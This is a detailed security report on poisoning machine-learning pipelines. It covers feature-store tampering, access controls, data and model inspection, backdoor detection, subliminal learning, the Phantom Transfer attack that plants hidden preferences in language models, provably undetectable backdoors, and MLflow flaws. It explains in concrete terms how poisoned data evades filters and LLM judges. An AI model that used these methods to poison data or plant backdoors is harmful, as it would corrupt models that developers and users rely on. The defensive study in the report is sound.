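If an attacker writes directly to the online store and replaces merchant 5127's count of 31 with a 0, the live model may approve the next transaction on a stolen card. This is only evasion at first, but it becomes poisoning when the false value enters the training history.

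For features that use both stores, SageMaker automatically copies online writes to the offline store, according to an answer on AWS re:Post's *SageMaker online and offline store question*. The copy takes up to 15 minutes. Feast can also send a value to both stores, and according to Feast's *Push*, one such write reaches all feature sets that use the same source. A firm that logs the live values behind each score and trains on the log is exposed in the same way.

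Such a write affects live models immediately and other models when they next train. It leaves a dated record in the offline store, but the two stores match, so comparing them does not expose the change. Since September 2026, SageMaker users can also change one feature without rewriting the rest of the record (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Feature Store now supports individual feature updates*, 2026). This saves engineers time, but it also lets an attacker make a narrow change in a single request.

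If an attacker dates the false record 31 December 2026, the timestamp rule keeps it in place over every genuine count until then. In Li and colleagues' design, the creation timestamp always comes after the event timestamp, so the firm can guard against this by rejecting records dated in the future.

### One column, several models

Suppose three of the firm's models use the 90-day chargeback count. The firm retrains the fraud model every night, the credit-limit model on the first of each month, and the third model, which sets how long to hold back a merchant's money, every quarter.

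The fraud model trains on the altered history on the night of the false backfill, 3 September. The credit-limit model does so on 1 October, as does the third model if its quarter starts then. If the firm repairs the column on 20 September, only the fraud model is affected, but if it does so on 5 October, it has to retrain all three. Until it retrains the fraud model, it also has to revert to a version more than a month old, because every nightly version since 3 September learned from the false counts.

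To find the affected models, the firm needs to know which training runs read the column and when. Li and colleagues point out that a model can use hundreds of features, which makes this hard to track. Feast recommends one named list of features per model version. From version 0.62, Feast can also tag each MLflow training run with the features it retrieved. But Feast doesn't tag a run if the training script reads the offline files directly.

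### Bitton and colleagues' modelled attack

Bitton and colleagues designed a simplified company network with deliberate flaws to work out how an outsider might poison a model through a feature store. The network's web server is open to the internet and runs a version of Apache that lets a remote attacker execute code. The feature store is on the internal network, but the firewall lets the web server connect to it. The store is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary request. Every hour, a training server trains a new model on fresh data from the feature store and deploys it.

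The researchers extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs. It takes facts about a network and rules about attacks and derives the chains of steps that lead to a given goal. Their rule for this kind of poisoning has ten preconditions, including write access to the training data and labels, continuous retraining, and a similar dataset on which the attacker can prepare the poison.

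In this network, the attacker takes over the web server, connects to the feature store from there, and alters the data through SQL injection. The next hourly training run then uses the altered data. The graph also contains a simpler path, in which the attacker sends queries to the public prediction service until it returns a wrong prediction. The researchers included only these two attack techniques to keep the graph readable.

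They score a path by multiplying the probability of each uncertain step and then multiplying the result by the impact:

poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

In the poisoning path, the values are 0.71 for the web server flaw, 0.61 for the SQL injection, 0.35 for the poisoning itself, and 0.66 for the impact. Poisoning does twice as much damage as evasion but requires two extra break-ins, so the method prioritizes evasion.

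The ranking is fragile because its probabilities are fixed conversions of ratings such as "low" and "medium", not derived from how often real attacks succeed. The paper is also inconsistent about the 0.35 probability, which its formula gives to attacks with high performance and its worked example gives to poisoning because its performance is low. The example makes more sense, but with the formula as printed, the poisoning path would also score 0.20.

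The ranking also assumes the attacker is an outsider. An employee who can already write to the feature store doesn't need either break-in, and by the same method their attack scores 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23, higher than the score for evasion.

The researchers calculated a risk for an invented network and did not break into a feature store or train a poisoned model. There seem to be no published cases of an attacker poisoning a production model through its feature store, and even experiments are scarce.

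Published software flaws show that feature stores can be open to attack. The feature store Feast keeps feature definitions, including transformation code, in a registry. *CVE-2026-56121*, a June 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Feast versions before 0.63.0. The registry server unpacked the code in a request before checking whether the sender had permission, and an attacker could use the unpacking step to run commands on the server.

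NVD's *CVE-2026-18948* (2026) covers a related flaw, in which malicious code stored in the registry runs on the server that supplies features. Red Hat, which sells a product that includes Feast, advises documenting that anyone who can write to the registry can effectively run code on that server. *CVE-2025-11157*, published by Croatia's computer emergency team (CERT.hr), describes an earlier flaw in a job that computes and saves features, and lists data poisoning as a possible result. All of these entries describe weaknesses, so evidence about attacks is still missing.

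### Separating writers from readers

The training job only needs to read the chargeback history, and the job that computes the chargeback count needs write access only to that feature set. If the firm gives each job its own identity with only those rights, an attacker who takes over the training job can't alter the stored data, and an attacker who takes over the chargeback job can't alter other features. Current products support this separation to different degrees.

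SageMaker lets a firm grant or deny access to each feature group, its term for a table of features. AWS's *Security and access control* suggests letting developer accounts read the offline store for training but not write to production accounts. When a firm shares a feature group between accounts, it can choose read-only, read-write or administrator rights, as AWS's *Enabling cross account access* sets out. But the offline store's files are in an ordinary storage bucket, so the firm also has to restrict who can write to the bucket.

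Hopsworks, a commercial platform with a feature store, organises access by project. *How we secure your data with Hopsworks* (Dowling, Buso and Kouzoupis, 2025) describes two main roles. A Data Scientist can read a project's data and run jobs, while a Data Owner can also write to all of the project's services. Each user has a separate identity in every project, so a job they start in one project can't use their rights in another. These roles are broad within a project, so a Data Owner who maintains the chargeback count can also write to the other features there. A firm that wants a narrower limit could give the chargeback job its own project.

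Feast defines the most fine-grained permissions, with separate ones for writing to the online and offline stores, but according to Feast's *Permission*, it enforces none of them by default. Martinoli and Arceo, in *Feast Launches RBAC!*, explain that this default keeps older installations working. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18941* lists the default as a vulnerability, because anyone who can reach the servers can use them without logging in.

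Turning on permissions in Feast still leaves gaps. Only Feast's servers check permissions, so a program that uses Feast locally bypasses them. Any user can do anything with a feature set that no permission rule covers. According to Feast's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, requests from one Feast service to another always succeed.

Azure's built-in role for people who only need to read features also lets them create and update feature sets, although Microsoft's *Manage access control for managed feature store* lists narrower permissions that a firm can use instead. Databricks' *Access control* says that its feature-store permissions don't govern the underlying data table. Whichever product it uses, a firm therefore has to check who can write to the files and tables beneath the store.

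Encryption at rest protects data from a thief who copies the files without the key, but it doesn't stop an authorised writer from storing false values. The storage system encrypts data before saving it and decrypts it for permitted users. In SageMaker, when a customer manages the key, anyone who writes, reads or deletes an online record must have permission to use that key for decryption. If an authorised writer saves a false count of 0, the service encrypts it just as it would a true count of 31. AWS can log each use of the key, which may help the firm find out who was active at the time, but the log doesn't show whether the value was true.

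### Reviewing changes and keeping history

Since the transformation code determines every value, the firm should treat a feature definition like any other production code. An engineer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and only a release program can write the result to the feature store's registry. The job should also record which version of the code produced each value.

Backfills need separate approval because reviewed code can still run on the wrong dates or on altered source data. The request should state the reason, the code version and the date range. The job can then write its results to a temporary table and list which old values would change. A genuine bug fix usually changes values for all the merchants the bug affected. If the stated reason is that the old code missed late chargebacks for all merchants, but the counts change for only 50, the approver should ask for an explanation.

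An append-only history makes mistakes and attacks easier to undo. AWS describes SageMaker's offline store as append-only, so even a deletion adds a new record, marked as deleted. After the backfill of 3 September, the firm could rebuild its training set from records written before that date. This works only if nobody can replace files in the bucket or upload records with false write times.

The firm should also save each night's joined training set and take a digest of it. Feast can save the set for later auditing, but the digest is a separate step. A digest for each row is more useful than one for the whole file, which shows only that something changed. With row digests, the firm can compare one night with the next.

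Suppose 20,000 new payments enter the training set each night and 20,000 old ones leave, so that 1,980,000 rows carry over from the previous night. The labels on these rows can change as disputes arrive, so the firm should compare them separately. The feature values describe the past and should stay the same unless the change comes from an approved backfill or late source data. If 90,000 old rows have new chargeback counts on the morning of 4 September and nobody approved a backfill, the firm should not promote that night's model.

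### Checking stored values against live ones

The firm can also compare its online and offline stores. For each merchant, the online value should match the offline record with the latest event timestamp, using the creation timestamp to break ties. The comparison must allow for normal delays, such as the 15 minutes SageMaker may need to copy a write. It can detect a false value that someone wrote to only one store, but it covers only current values because the online store has no history.

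A log of the feature values used in live scoring can reveal later changes to past values. When the firm scored the €84 payment on 16 June, the online store supplied a count of 4, and the scoring program logged it. After the false backfill, the point-in-time join supplies 0 for the same payment. A nightly program can compare the logged and joined values for every payment and report differences that no approved correction explains. The log has to be stored where the people who write features can't change it. If the firm also uses the log as training data, the comparison is no longer useful because both values come from the log.

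To detect online writes that spread to the offline store, the firm can recompute a random sample of values from the raw records using the reviewed code. If merchant 5127 has 31 disputes in the chargeback table, a stored count of 0 is wrong even if both stores and the log contain it. The sample has to be large enough to include some of the altered values. If an attacker changed values for 50 of the firm's 40,000 merchants, a random sample of 1,000 merchants would include about one of them on average and would miss them all in more than a quarter of cases.

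Recomputation can't detect false raw records. If the attacker removed the disputes from the chargeback table before the store read it, the recomputed count is just as wrong as the stored one. To detect that attack, the firm has to compare its table with the banks' records or look for suspicious patterns, for example by running statistical checks on the feature columns.

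## The case for inspecting data and models

The payment firm can look for suspicious patterns in its raw records and inspect the model it trained on them. The best argument for inspection is that it needs no one else's cooperation. The firm can't make thousands of merchants secure their computers, and a language-model developer can't make the owners of millions of web pages sign their text, but both can examine the data they receive.

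Inspection also catches accidents. If a bank starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, the change harms the model whether a careless programmer or a thief made it. In both cases, a simple range check catches the change, while a signature on the bank's file would still be valid. OWASP observes that ordinary quality control also helps against malicious changes, as long as they break a rule that the data should follow.

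Developers can run these checks before training. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) count this as a benefit in *Phantom Transfer* because catching an attack early avoids a costly training run. The saving is small for a fraud-detection model retrained nightly and large for a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Checks on rows and columns

A schema check compares each record with a written description of what it should contain. At the payment firm, it would reject a payment without a merchant, a negative chargeback count, or a label other than fraud or legitimate. It can also compare fields within a record, for example to reject a 90-day count that is lower than the 30-day count.

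A drift check compares a whole column with an earlier version of it. It might compute the column's mean or its share of zeros each night and hold the training run if that figure has changed too much.

If an attacker changes the 90-day chargeback count from 3 to 0 in 300 of the 2,000,000 rows, the column's total falls by 900 and its mean by 900 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.00045. If the mean was 0.2, that is a change of about 0.2%. An alarm set at a 2% change would not go off until the attacker had changed more than 2,600 such rows.

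The firm could set the alarm at 0.2%, but ordinary nights would then trigger it. If the 20,000 payments added to the set one night average 0.245 chargebacks instead of 0.2, the mean moves as far as it did in the attack.

The change is easier to see in smaller groups. If all 300 rows belong to one merchant with 400 rows in the set, that merchant's mean drops from 3 to 0.75. But the firm has 40,000 merchants, so if an alarm on each merchant's mean goes off by chance one night in a thousand, somebody has to look into about 40 false alarms every morning.

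Outlier detection scores each row by how unusual it is. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. Unusual rows end up alone after only a few splits. This method would probably miss the 300 altered rows, because 0 is a very common chargeback count. An altered row would look unusual only if its other features rarely occur with a 0.

OWASP also suggests training several models on random selections of the data and then running every training row through them. If a row is labeled legitimate but most of the models give it a fraud score of 0.97, an analyst should look at it. This works well for isolated false labels. A backdoor is harder to find, because a random half of the data still contains about half of the poisoned rows. The models may learn the trigger from those rows and then predict the false labels on the rest.

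### Traces inside the network

Two older methods examine a trained network's representation of each example. This representation is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces just before the final answer.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that the first method relies on a backdoored network giving clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. The network labels an honest payment legitimate because it resembles other honest payments, but it labels a poisoned payment that looks like fraud legitimate only because the amount is €417.93. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects its representations of all examples with the same label, and compresses them to fewer dimensions. The defender then uses the k-means algorithm to divide them into two clusters, hoping that one contains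 the poisoned examples.

However, k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning, for example by checking whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. With 300 poisoned rows among almost 2,000,000 legitimate ones, k-means would more likely separate large legitimate payments from small ones.

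The second method looks for a "spectral signature". The defender again trains a network on the suspect data and, for each label, computes the average representation R̄. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then gives the direction v along which that label's representations vary most. Each example x gets the score:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

An example with a high score lies far from the average in that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In the experiments in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), this often removed every poisoned example. The retrained network's error rate on inputs with the trigger came within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

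These were image attacks with visible triggers and false labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images without a visible trigger. The researchers placed 100 of them among 800 and gave the defence the category to search. It flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those was poisoned, and in the best test it found about half of the poisoned images. The researchers think it failed because the network represented poisoned and clean images similarly.

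Both methods need a trained network, so they lose the advantage of stopping bad data before the run. The payment firm can train its model twice a night, but a language-model developer would need to use a smaller model in place of the real one.

### Judges and audits

A schema can't check much about free text, so developers of language models use other filters. One counts words and removes examples containing any word that is much more frequent than in a trusted dataset. Another uses a language model as a judge, which reads every example and decides whether to keep it. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge first read up to 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes, then searched the whole dataset for them.

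A post-training audit examines the finished model. Petri, an automated tool, uses one language model to question the suspect model over several turns and another to score the conversation. In a prefill audit, the auditor writes the start of the answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the suspect model completes it. Auditors can also ask the model what its favourite thing is.

Nobody can question a fraud model this way, but the payment firm can test it on invented payments. It could score 100,000 copies of one obviously fraudulent payment, one at each amount from €0.01 to €1,000.00, and a sudden drop in the fraud score at €417.93 would stand out. If the trigger also required a certain minute of the day, the firm would have to score 144 million copies, and every further feature would multiply that number again.

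### Subliminal learning

Text filters rely on visible differences between harmful and harmless examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it came to like owls too.

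A teacher model can also pass on a preference through ordinary sentences, and a filter that checks what the sentences mean would not detect it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a teacher that preferred a certain animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted the teacher's preference.

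Some countermeasures act during training instead. One adds the instruction that produced the trait to every training example, but according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), such methods require the defender to know the trait in advance. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes liminal training, a modified form of fine-tuning that suppressed the traits more reliably than paraphrasing did and kept much of the intended improvement in mathematics.

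Subliminal learning looked like a limited threat at first because it seemed to need a teacher and a student built on the same model. When the student was Alibaba's Qwen and the teacher OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. An attacker would have needed to know which model the victim planned to fine-tune and have access to that model.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues removed that limit with Phantom Transfer, an attack first published in February 2026 and later revised. They started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. A teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote new, very short answers, and the researchers removed any that alluded to the preferred subject. The rest looked like material for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one answer in a pro-UK set only converts 15 degrees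 Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

They then fine-tuned four student models and asked each one 50 questions, such as which president it liked best. The table shows how often the students named the target when the teacher was Google's Gemma-3. Students trained on clean answers named the target less than 1% of the time on average.

| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
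| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo-2 | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

These figures average 51%. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was 37%, partly because its pro-Stalin data never raised the rate above 2%. The paper gives 51% as the average for both teachers, but the average calculated from its tables is 44%. Three other student models picked up preferences from Gemma-3's data, though unevenly. Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4 named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%.

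The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted 10% of the rows at random. They gave some of the others far more help than a real defender would have. One judge received a description of the attack, including its target and examples of what to look for, and flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A judge without this help flagged at most 1.2% of them but flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so its choices had little to do with the poison.

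On average across all students and targets, the models named the target in 56% of answers after the random deletion and in 48% after the informed judge had filtered the data. When another model paraphrased every answer, the rate fell to 36%. The researchers call these reductions marginal, which seems fair for the judge. Most conditions had only one training run, and results varied a lot. With OLMo-2 as the student and Stalin as the target, the rate rose from 2% to 35% after random deletion of a tenth of the data. But paraphrasing gave a lower rate than random deletion in 15 of the 16 pairings of student and target, so it probably weakens the attack without stopping it.

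In another test, a classifier trained on actual poisoned answers cut the rate for the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini to 0%, but the rates for the other three attacks were still between 34% and 56%. The classifier had to choose among five categories and was right only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods also failed, but the test put them at a disadvantage. They look for a minority of examples that differs from the rest, and every example in these datasets appears to have been poisoned. They also worked on representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods use a network trained on the suspect data. The informed judge's failure is more informative because the judge didn't need a clean majority for comparison.

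The attack also depends on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, which limits who can carry it out. In tests on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Adding clean data weakened the attack, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where 250 poisoned documents sufficed at every size. Phantom Transfer could therefore be used by a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning set, or by someone who trained a model whose answers the developer uses as training data, but probably not by someone who buys a few expired web domains. A developer could defend against it by diluting a suspect dataset, but would need plenty of data known to be clean.

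Nobody yet knows how the preference transfers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subtle wording and well-known subjects during pretraining, which would explain why the effect carries over between model families and survives paraphrasing.

### What audits of the poisoned models found

The researchers audited student models trained on the pro-Reagan data. Petri scored them between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, but it scored an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model 6.4. Direct questions distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one much better. A language model used to judge the answers flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of the evaluations of the clean model.

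That judge rarely identified the problem. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3, and none for the other two models. A developer would know that the model needed a closer look but not which data to remove. The comparison is also imperfect because one clean Gemma-3 model served as the control for all four students.

The researchers also built a backdoored version from 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, in which a mention of Reagan was meant to trigger a preference for Catholicism. The backdoor worked on all four students, and still worked despite the informed judge and paraphrasing. With the backdoor, direct questions raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. None of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

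Any audit that relies on asking the model questions can miss a backdoor, because the auditor may never use the trigger. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend adding methods that examine the model's internals, such as comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They didn't test such methods.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better filters or audits might one day catch Phantom Transfer. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given certain assumptions, some backdoors will escape every practical inspection. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but can get any application approved by slightly changing the details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

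In the researchers' first construction, the company adds a part to the model that treats some details of the application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the added part overrides the model's answer. Only the company has the private key, so nobody else can feasibly find an application on which the altered model differs from the original, however many they try. Seeing earlier rigged applications doesn't help them find new ones. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the added part, which the researchers made no effort to hide.

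The second construction withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with a single hidden layer, which computes:

decision(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application written as a list of numbers. The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers drawn before training, and training sets only the wᵢ. The company follows the agreed procedure on the bank's own data, except that it draws the gᵢ from a rigged source. Adding a secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each term and reverses the decision. To tell the rigged gᵢ from random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

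The result assumes that the attacker is the company that trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. The proof for the second construction covers only networks that keep their first layer random, but developers normally train all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive this further training. They also say that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, citing spectral signatures.

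The proof therefore matters most to the payment firm if it hires someone else to train its model or if an insider controls the training job. The proof doesn't give the same protection to a thief who adds €417.93 payments to the data. The firm could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the job used them, but that means verifying the training process, which inspection alone can't do.

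*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a proof that favours the defender when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

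Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When one secret position in the sequence decided whether an input was a trigger, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, neither side's models did better than guessing on new inputs. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

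However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. If the firm's analysts discover a batch of thefts that the model should have blocked, they may work out that €417.93 is the common factor, but the theorem doesn't help them realise that a backdoor exists. In a further test, Kaneko had the defender find examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that activated the backdoor. This worked when the trigger consisted of up to eight phrases that all had to appear, but failed in most runs with ten.

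### What the filters did stop

The defences that failed against Phantom Transfer worked on cruder attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested the defences on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". Word counting and the uninformed judge each found all the poisoned examples. Word counting removed no clean examples, while the judge removed 6% of them, some of which were objectionable for other reasons.

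Two other datasets were meant to change a model's behaviour through seemingly innocent facts. One described Hitler's life, and an informed judge and word counting with a clean reference set both found every poisoned example. The judge also found every poisoned example in the other dataset, which was about Israeli dishes, but word counting found none.

The judge also did well against two attacks that hide answers in a code, for example by naming a different flower for each option in a multiple-choice question. For each attack, the judge screened a mix of 1,035 coded examples and 1,035 ordinary ones. It removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one. But it had the code book, so this result is little evidence of how well a defender would do against a new code. Of these tests, only the one with "BadMagick" gave the defender no inside knowledge.

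Even so, filters make an attacker's job harder. A filter for strange text could easily detect the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Phantom Transfer passed every such filter but needed a large share of the dataset. Hu and colleagues' software notes come closest to looking innocent while making up only a small share of the data, but a developer who searched for thousands of documents recommending the same unfamiliar command would have a good chance of finding them.

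## The case for restricting who can write to experiment trackers and model registries

Inspection means searching for something an attacker has tried to hide. Checking permissions is much easier, because the program only has to identify which account is making the request. If a contractor's account can't write to the payment firm's model storage, the contractor can't use it to replace the fraud model, however well disguised the replacement is.

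Write restrictions also protect a file before any program has computed its digest. If only the training job's account can write to its output folder, no other account can replace the file before then. The same rule prevents accidents, such as a researcher overwriting a file by rerunning an old script that still saves to the production folder.

MLflow already has permissions for each experiment and registered model, and cloud providers have them for storage. Few accounts need to write, so the firm can remove write access from most of its staff without disrupting their work. Dozens of people may have good reason to read the fraud model's records, but only the release script needs to move the *champion* alias.

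### What a tracker and a registry store

An MLflow server keeps its records of runs, versions and aliases in a database and its files in separate artifact storage, often a cloud storage bucket. On the morning after the firm promotes version 212, the chain might look like this:

| Item | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Alias *champion* | Database | Version 212 |
| Version 212 | Database | Run 8f3c, tagged as approved, files at fraud/8f3c/model |
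| Run 8f3c | Database | Settings, 91% of known frauds caught |
| Weights file | Artifact storage | The numbers that make up the model |

The serving program uses the alias to find the model file's address, then loads the file from there, so anyone who can change the alias, the address or the file can change the model in production. The model's version number stays the same even if its file changes.

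### What an attacker can change

Suppose the current model catches 91% of known frauds and a poisoned one catches 85%. Anyone who can write to the run's record can log 92% for the poisoned model, and the release script will promote it. A tampered training job can do this without extra rights because it calculates the figure itself. A researcher who wants a favourite design to win can also do it without extra rights, even with no interest in enabling fraud.

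To prevent this, the firm can have a separate evaluator program load the saved model file and test it on payments the training job can't read. The evaluator then writes the result to a record that neither the job nor the researchers can edit. This stops false figures, but a model that really scores 91% can still let through every payment of €417.93.

Even a true result applies only to the file the evaluator tested. Suppose the evaluator finishes at 03:20, someone overwrites the weights at 05:30, and the serving program loads the new ones at 06:00. Version 212 still has the same run, metrics and approval in the registry. The firm can close this gap by making the folder read-only for everyone once the job ends, or by comparing digests when the model loads, which the next section covers.

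An attacker can also move the *champion* alias to another version without changing any files. Version 180 may have passed every test at the time but miss a type of fraud that has appeared since. Engineers move the alias back when a new model performs badly, so the switch looks like routine work. If the registry stores only the alias's current target, an attacker who restores it an hour later leaves no trace there.

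The registry's permissions don't stop someone who can write directly to the storage bucket. An engineer might still have this access from an old project. The feature store's offline files have the same weakness. MLflow can reduce it by passing all uploads and downloads through its own server, so that only the server needs credentials for the bucket. The firm can then withdraw everyone else's access, but it relies entirely on the server to check each request.

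### Model files that run code

Python programs often save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions on the computer that loads it. A malicious model can therefore take over that computer while loading, before it scores any payments. At the firm, that computer could run the evaluator, which is supposed to check the training job's work, or the serving system, which handles live payments.

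Safer formats leave out the instructions. Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores a short description of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program supplies the code for the model's structure, so the file doesn't need to contain any. MLflow 3.11.1 improved support for two other formats, torch.export for neural networks built with the PyTorch library and skops for simpler models. Skops loads only the types of object that the user trusts, and MLflow had to extend its built-in list of trusted types so that skops would accept models from LightGBM, a decision-tree library.

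A firm can also configure MLflow to refuse all pickle files. But *pypi mlflow 3.11.1*, a copy of that version's release notes, lists a fix for this setting, which had been ineffective for pyfunc, MLflow's general-purpose model type. A firm that had turned pickle off before then may have wrongly believed it was protected. It can check the setting by trying to load a harmless pickle file and seeing whether MLflow rejects it.

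Scanning is the fallback for models that exist only as pickle files. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would call. Some scanners reject functions on a list of dangerous ones, so attackers can look for one that the list omits. Stricter scanners accept only the few functions needed to rebuild a model's weights, but they also reject some legitimate models. The payment firm doesn't need a scanner for its own nightly model because it can choose a format other than pickle.

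The files packaged with a model's weights can also be dangerous. MLflow 3.8.1 fixed a flaw that let a malicious model artifact inject commands. The release notes for 3.11.1 list a fix for another flaw, in which a model's description file could run a script in the viewer's browser. If the viewer were an approver, the script might be able to act with the approver's rights.

A safe format such as safetensors only stops a model file from running code. The file can still contain the weights of a backdoored fraud-detection model.

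### Three MLflow flaws published in May 2026

Three MLflow flaws that became public within two weeks of each other show how permission checks can fail. Each has a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known software flaw, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | What it allowed | Account needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2614 | 11 May | 7.5 (High) | Reading files on the server | No | 3.10.0 |
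| CVE-2026-2734 | 21 May | 6.5 (Medium) | Listing all model versions | Yes | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2651 | 25 May | 9.0 (Critical) | Overwriting other users' artifacts | Yes | 3.10.0 |

CVE-2026-2651 matters most for poisoning. It affects MLflow servers that pass files through to storage and have permissions switched on. MLflow uploads large files in several parts, and the server didn't check whether the user was allowed to write to their destination, so anyone with an ordinary account could overwrite another user's model. The official record, MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), lists the possible results as including model supply chain poisoning and code execution on the computer that loads the changed model. An attacker could use this flaw to replace the file as in the 05:30 example, without needing access to the bucket.

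The record is inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its description lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0 as vulnerable and 3.10.0 as the fix. Under Python's numbering rules, 3.10.1.dev0 is a development build that comes after 3.10.0, so 3.10.0 would be both vulnerable and fixed. Other databases also give different fixed versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2220* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, lists 3.10.0 and 3.10.1 as vulnerable and 3.11.0rc0, a test release, as the first fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) also recommends upgrading to a 3.11.0 test release, while Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package* (2026) lists 3.10.0 as a sufficient upgrade.

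SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-2651* identifies the fix as change number 20919, which added multipart uploads to the list of protected operations. MLflow's changelog (2026) lists that change under version 3.10.0, released on 20 February, so 3.9.0 and earlier releases are vulnerable and 3.10.0 is not. The odd upper limit probably arose because MLflow's developers had already labelled their working copy 3.10.1.dev0 when somebody found the flaw in it, and they then copied the fix into the 3.10.0 release.

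A firm on 3.10.0 can therefore treat a warning about this flaw as a false alarm, but it should still upgrade, because 3.11.1 fixed other security problems. The timing is more worrying, because the fix came out about three months before the public warning and appears in the changelog only as a number in a long list headed "Small bug fixes and documentation updates". A firm that upgrades only when it hears about a security problem would have run the vulnerable version until the end of May.

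OSV's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user list every version of every registered model, whatever their permissions. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-2734*, the list could include model names, descriptions, tags and the addresses of the source files. This flaw didn't let anyone change a model, but on a server that also had the overwriting flaw, an attacker could have used the list to choose which files to change.

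Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-2614 without an account. When someone registers a model version, MLflow is supposed to check that the stated source is a permitted location. Debian's *CVE-2026-2614* explains that one kind of registration request skipped this check, so the registry could later return files from the server's disk as if they belonged to a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) scores it lower than the overwriting flaw because it exposes data without changing any. But a server's disk may hold the password to its database or storage, which an attacker could use to change the data there.

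There is no sign that anyone used the overwriting flaw to poison a model. As of 26 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of a demonstration but no real attacks, according to its assessment in the MITRE record. Snyk lists the estimated probability of exploitation as 0.05%. The severity score of 9.0 reflects the damage a successful attack could do. Under that scoring, the attacker needs an account and another user must take some action, such as loading the model.

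### A login is not a permission check

A login establishes who the user is, but the server must still check whether that user may perform each operation. Two of the May flaws arose because MLflow listed the operations that needed this check and allowed any operation not on the lists. Debian traces CVE-2026-2734 to several lists that omitted the search operation. *CVE-2026-2651*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, found that the code that selected which requests to check didn't recognise the addresses for multipart uploads.

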